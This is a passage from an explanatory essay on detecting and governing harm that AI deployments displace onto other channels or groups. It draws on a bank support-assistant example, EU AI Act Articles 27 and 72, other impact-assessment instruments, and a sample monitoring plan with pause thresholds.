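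Strict correction makes real harm harder to find. Under the Bonferroni limit, the smallest displacement the bank is likely to detect on the phone line rises from 77 complaints to about 99. A false alarm might mean a few hours of reading case notes, whereas missed harm could cost customers money for months. It therefore makes sense to name one or two main catchment areas in advance, base the verdict on a strict test of those, and use the looser method to decide which of the others to investigate.

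Corrections of this kind do not remove bias. If the two regions were already diverging before the launch, a very small p-value may only confirm that they diverged.

### A smaller total can be worse

Suppose a bank's AI model blocks suspicious card payments, and fraudsters respond by phoning older customers and persuading them to transfer money. After allowing for the trend in a control region, the monthly cases are:

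| Victims of fraud | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 150 | 90 |
| 70 and over | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 200 | 160 |

The total has fallen by a fifth, but 20 more older people are losing money each month. If a case in the older group does *w* times as much harm as one in the younger group, the change in harm is −60 + 20*w*, so the model does more harm than good once *w* exceeds 3. A weight above 3 could be reasonable, because a pensioner who has sent her savings to a stranger may never recover them, while a bank usually refunds a stolen-card payment.

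The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing would call this malign displacement. It also uses the term when the same amount of crime falls on fewer victims or moves to a place where it does more damage. Displacement can also be benign, as when a street drug market moves from a residential area to a remote one.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Managing Displacement* argues that a project protecting elderly people, children or immigrants could be worthwhile even if all the crime moved to people better able to cope with it. The guide also warns that researchers have little evidence that displacement follows the routes that theory predicts, so a plan to steer it may fail. It adds that steering harm towards anyone raises ethical problems, and that some of the community will object.

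### Should the total or the distribution decide?

People who would decide by the total argue that everyone's harm should count equally. Weighting harm by vulnerability, they say, lets evaluators favour the groups they care about or reach the answer their employer wants. They also object that a rule against leaving any group worse off would block most improvements, since almost any change to a service hurts someone. If the total improves, the organisation can compensate the people who were harmed and still have a net gain.

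Those who put distribution first reply that the same number of cases can do different amounts of harm, as the fraud example shows. Organisations also seldom compensate the losers, who may not know that an AI system contributed to their loss. A further objection is that some harms violate rights, and a benefit to one person does not cancel a violation of another's.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a guidance note for EU-funded researchers, follows the rights-based view. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the note's method rates likelihood and severity for each right on a four-level scale, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. Strong privacy protection therefore cannot hide discrimination. The note carries a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance.

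Rating each right separately solves only part of the problem. An assessor can still average across people within one right, for example by rating the risk to property as low because most customers are safer. Separate ratings also don't determine the verdict when a deployment improves protection of one right but weakens protection of another.

The main question is whether a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another. Measurement can't settle this, but it can show whether the answer matters in a given case. If every group gains, the system is acceptable whichever answer is right, and if every group loses, it is unacceptable either way. The evaluator should therefore report the total, the result for each group likely to be vulnerable, and how much weight those groups' results would need for the verdict to change. An organisation that has only the total is already assuming, perhaps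 without noticing, that one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

### What current laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act places most of its obligations on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or set credit scores. A support assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but the bank would have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment if it used AI for credit scoring. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, that duty applies to anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, and to certain high-risk uses by public bodies and by private companies that provide public services.

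Before first using the system, the organisation has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The affected groups in an assessment under Article 27 of the EU AI Act do not have to be users, so an assessor can include anyone who might be harmed. But Article 27 does not require the organisation to measure harm after launch. The organisation must update the assessment only if it considers that something has changed, and if it never measures displaced harm, it will have little reason to think that anything has.

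Article 27 of the EU AI Act now applies from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that changed the date, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as reported in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Organisations will have to send a completed questionnaire to a national authority, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a draft of the questionnaire.

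Article 72 requires monitoring after launch, which it calls post-market monitoring. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the provider, usually the developer, must systematically collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life. The provider uses this data to check that the system still meets the Act's technical requirements, which is a narrower task than finding out whom it harms. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 155* extends this to other devices and software. That might include the software that routes calls from disappointed chat users, but not the staff who answer them.

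Article 72 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, although its application date is still 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology laws, lists it as applicable from the 2026 date to AI in certain regulated products. However, the rules that define high-risk systems, and the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor, do not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template.

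Three other instruments address similar issues. One is ISO/IEC 42005:2025, a voluntary international standard that offers guidance for assessing how an AI system affects individuals and society. It recommends that organisations consider unintended uses, foreseeable misuse and people whom the system affects indirectly, and that they review the assessment over time.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete before they use software to make or support administrative decisions. The answers determine an impact level from I to IV, and higher levels carry stricter requirements. The questions cover effects on the rights, health and economic interests of individuals and communities. The questionnaire does not measure effects after launch, but the directive that mandates it also requires departments to monitor outcomes for unintended results.

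HUDERIA is a voluntary method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Assessors analyse the context, consult the people affected, rate possible harms by factors such as scale and reversibility, and plan how to reduce them. They are supposed to repeat the exercise as circumstances change.

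| Instrument | Must assessors look beyond the intended outcome? | Must anyone measure after deployment? | Do people who are not users count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 | Yes, for risks to affected groups | No, only update the description | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Partly, through interactions with other systems | Yes, for compliance | Not explicitly |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Recommended | Review recommended | Recommended |
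| Canada's assessment | Yes | Yes, under the directive behind it | Yes |
| HUDERIA | Recommended | Repeated review recommended | Recommended |

Canada's rules come closest to requiring a search for displaced harm. All five instruments allow an organisation to add a control area or a count in a named catchment area, but none requires either, so the bank could comply with all of them and still not learn that its complaints had moved to the phone line.

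### Who can carry out the assessment?

An assessment can measure something precisely and still miss the harm. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that institutions construct "impacts" as stand-ins for harm that they can measure and act on. An environmental assessment, for example, estimates pollution in a river, but not the illnesses or spoiled crops it may cause. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* uses the example of a hiring algorithm, where the impact is a difference in error rates between men and women and the harm is that someone unfairly loses a job.

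The bank's complaint count is a stand-in of this kind. Metcalf and colleagues recommend keeping measures as close to the harm as possible and involving the people affected in choosing them. For the bank, that would mean counting unrefunded double charges and asking customers what they did when the chat failed.

Published measures will not help much in reaching a verdict. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers. 57% assessed the model, 43% its output, and only 25% how users interact with the output (some measures fall into more than one group). Few came with guidance on what result should prompt a change to the system. The collection ended in early 2024, so newer measures may be better.

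According to Metcalf and colleagues, an assessment creates accountability only if it goes to a body that can order changes. A company that commissions an assessment of its effects on human rights usually decides for itself which findings to act on. Article 27 is somewhat stronger because it requires the organisation to notify an authority of the results, but it does not require the authority's approval to use the system. Under the amended Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documents from that authority, but they will see displaced harm only if someone has recorded it.

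Even a well-meaning assessor may lack the necessary access. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that typically no party sees or controls a whole AI supply chain. One company may train the model, a second host it and a third add instructions and filters, and each can observe only its own part. In their invented example, an employee tells a company chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves messages about late nights and deadlines, another classifies the case as a crisis, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file, even though each component could pass its own test.

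Neumann and Singh argue that tests of a single component miss such effects, while tests of the finished application may detect them without revealing the cause. Not knowing the cause is less of a problem for displacement, because the bank can establish that complaints moved by comparing two regions, without knowing anything about the model. It needs the suppliers' logs to fix the problem, so it should secure access to them in its contracts.

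This work requires more than one person or organisation. The bank's analysts can count complaints, but an evaluator outside the product team should choose the catchment areas and analyse the results. Customers and phone staff can suggest routes, and outsiders such as the ombudsman hold records that the bank lacks. A manager whose bonus does not depend on the target metric should have the authority to pause the system.

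### Does regulation itself displace harm?

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that risk-based regulation, which puts stricter rules on riskier systems, tends to displace harm instead of eliminating it. In the paper's main scenario, a regulator requires bias audits for high-risk AI in hiring and credit. Companies respond by splitting one system into several components that each fall below the threshold. The components pass their audits, but together they still discriminate. Smaller firms leave the market because they cannot afford to comply.

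The mechanism is plausible, since companies have motives and alternatives just as burglars do. But Paz calls the scenario illustrative and then describes it as "a pattern repeatedly observed", without offering data or documenting any cases. The AI Act also blocks part of this route, because a system on its high-risk list stays high-risk if it profiles people, even when it only prepares a decision for someone else.

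Paz also argues that conventional measures of success miss the harm. If so, a fall in recorded discrimination could mean either that the rules worked or that they hid the problem, and no result would count against the theory. Criminologists who investigated the same suspicion found that displacement is usually partial. They could tell only because they named the places where crime might move and counted it there.

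Researchers could do the same with the AI Act's new dates. A lender that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design can apparently avoid Article 27, while one that starts in January 2028 with a newly marketed system cannot. If the rules shift the timing of activity, launches should cluster just before 2 December 2027, and lenders should then delay redesigning old systems. Researchers could look for both patterns in procurement records and company announcements if they start collecting them before the deadline.

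### A one-page displacement section

The hardest entry is the threshold for pausing the system. Waiting for a statistically significant change in the total could take years, but a threshold that is too low will stop a harmless system. Suppose the bank will pause its assistant if phone and branch complaints exceed the expected number by 60 in any month, which is half of the expected gain in the chat. If the assistant is moving 110 complaints a month to those channels, the first month has about a 95% chance of triggering a pause. If it is moving none, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.5% a month, or at most 17% over a year.

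The bank's section might then read as follows.

The assistant will run in the northern region's chat from 1 March to 30 September 2027. The southern region will keep its current chat and serve as the control. The baseline period for both regions is August 2026 to February 2027.

| Route | Catchment area and measure | Last count | Data holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or branch | Complaints from customers who used the chat in the previous two weeks | 14 October 2027 | Complaints team |
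| Later dispute | Card disputes within 90 days of a chat | 29 December 2027 | Card operations |
| Escalation | Ombudsman cases that began with a chat | 30 June 2028 | Ombudsman |
| Giving up | Apparent double charges still unrefunded after 30 days, and a customer survey | 30 October 2027 | Card operations; outside survey firm |
| Staff clean-up | Hours spent on manual corrections per 1,000 chats | 30 September 2027 | Back office |

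The main test is the number of phone and branch complaints. The bank will report that it found no serious displacement only if the upper end of the 95% interval is below 30 a month. It will report every measure separately for customers over 70 and for those with less than £500 in their accounts.

The head of complaints, who does not report to the product team, will return the chat to human staff if any of these happens:

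- phone and branch complaints exceed the expected number by 60 in a month;
- the share of double charges refunded within 30 days falls by 10 percentage points in either of the two customer groups;
- a customer misses a mortgage or rent payment because of a wrong answer from the assistant.
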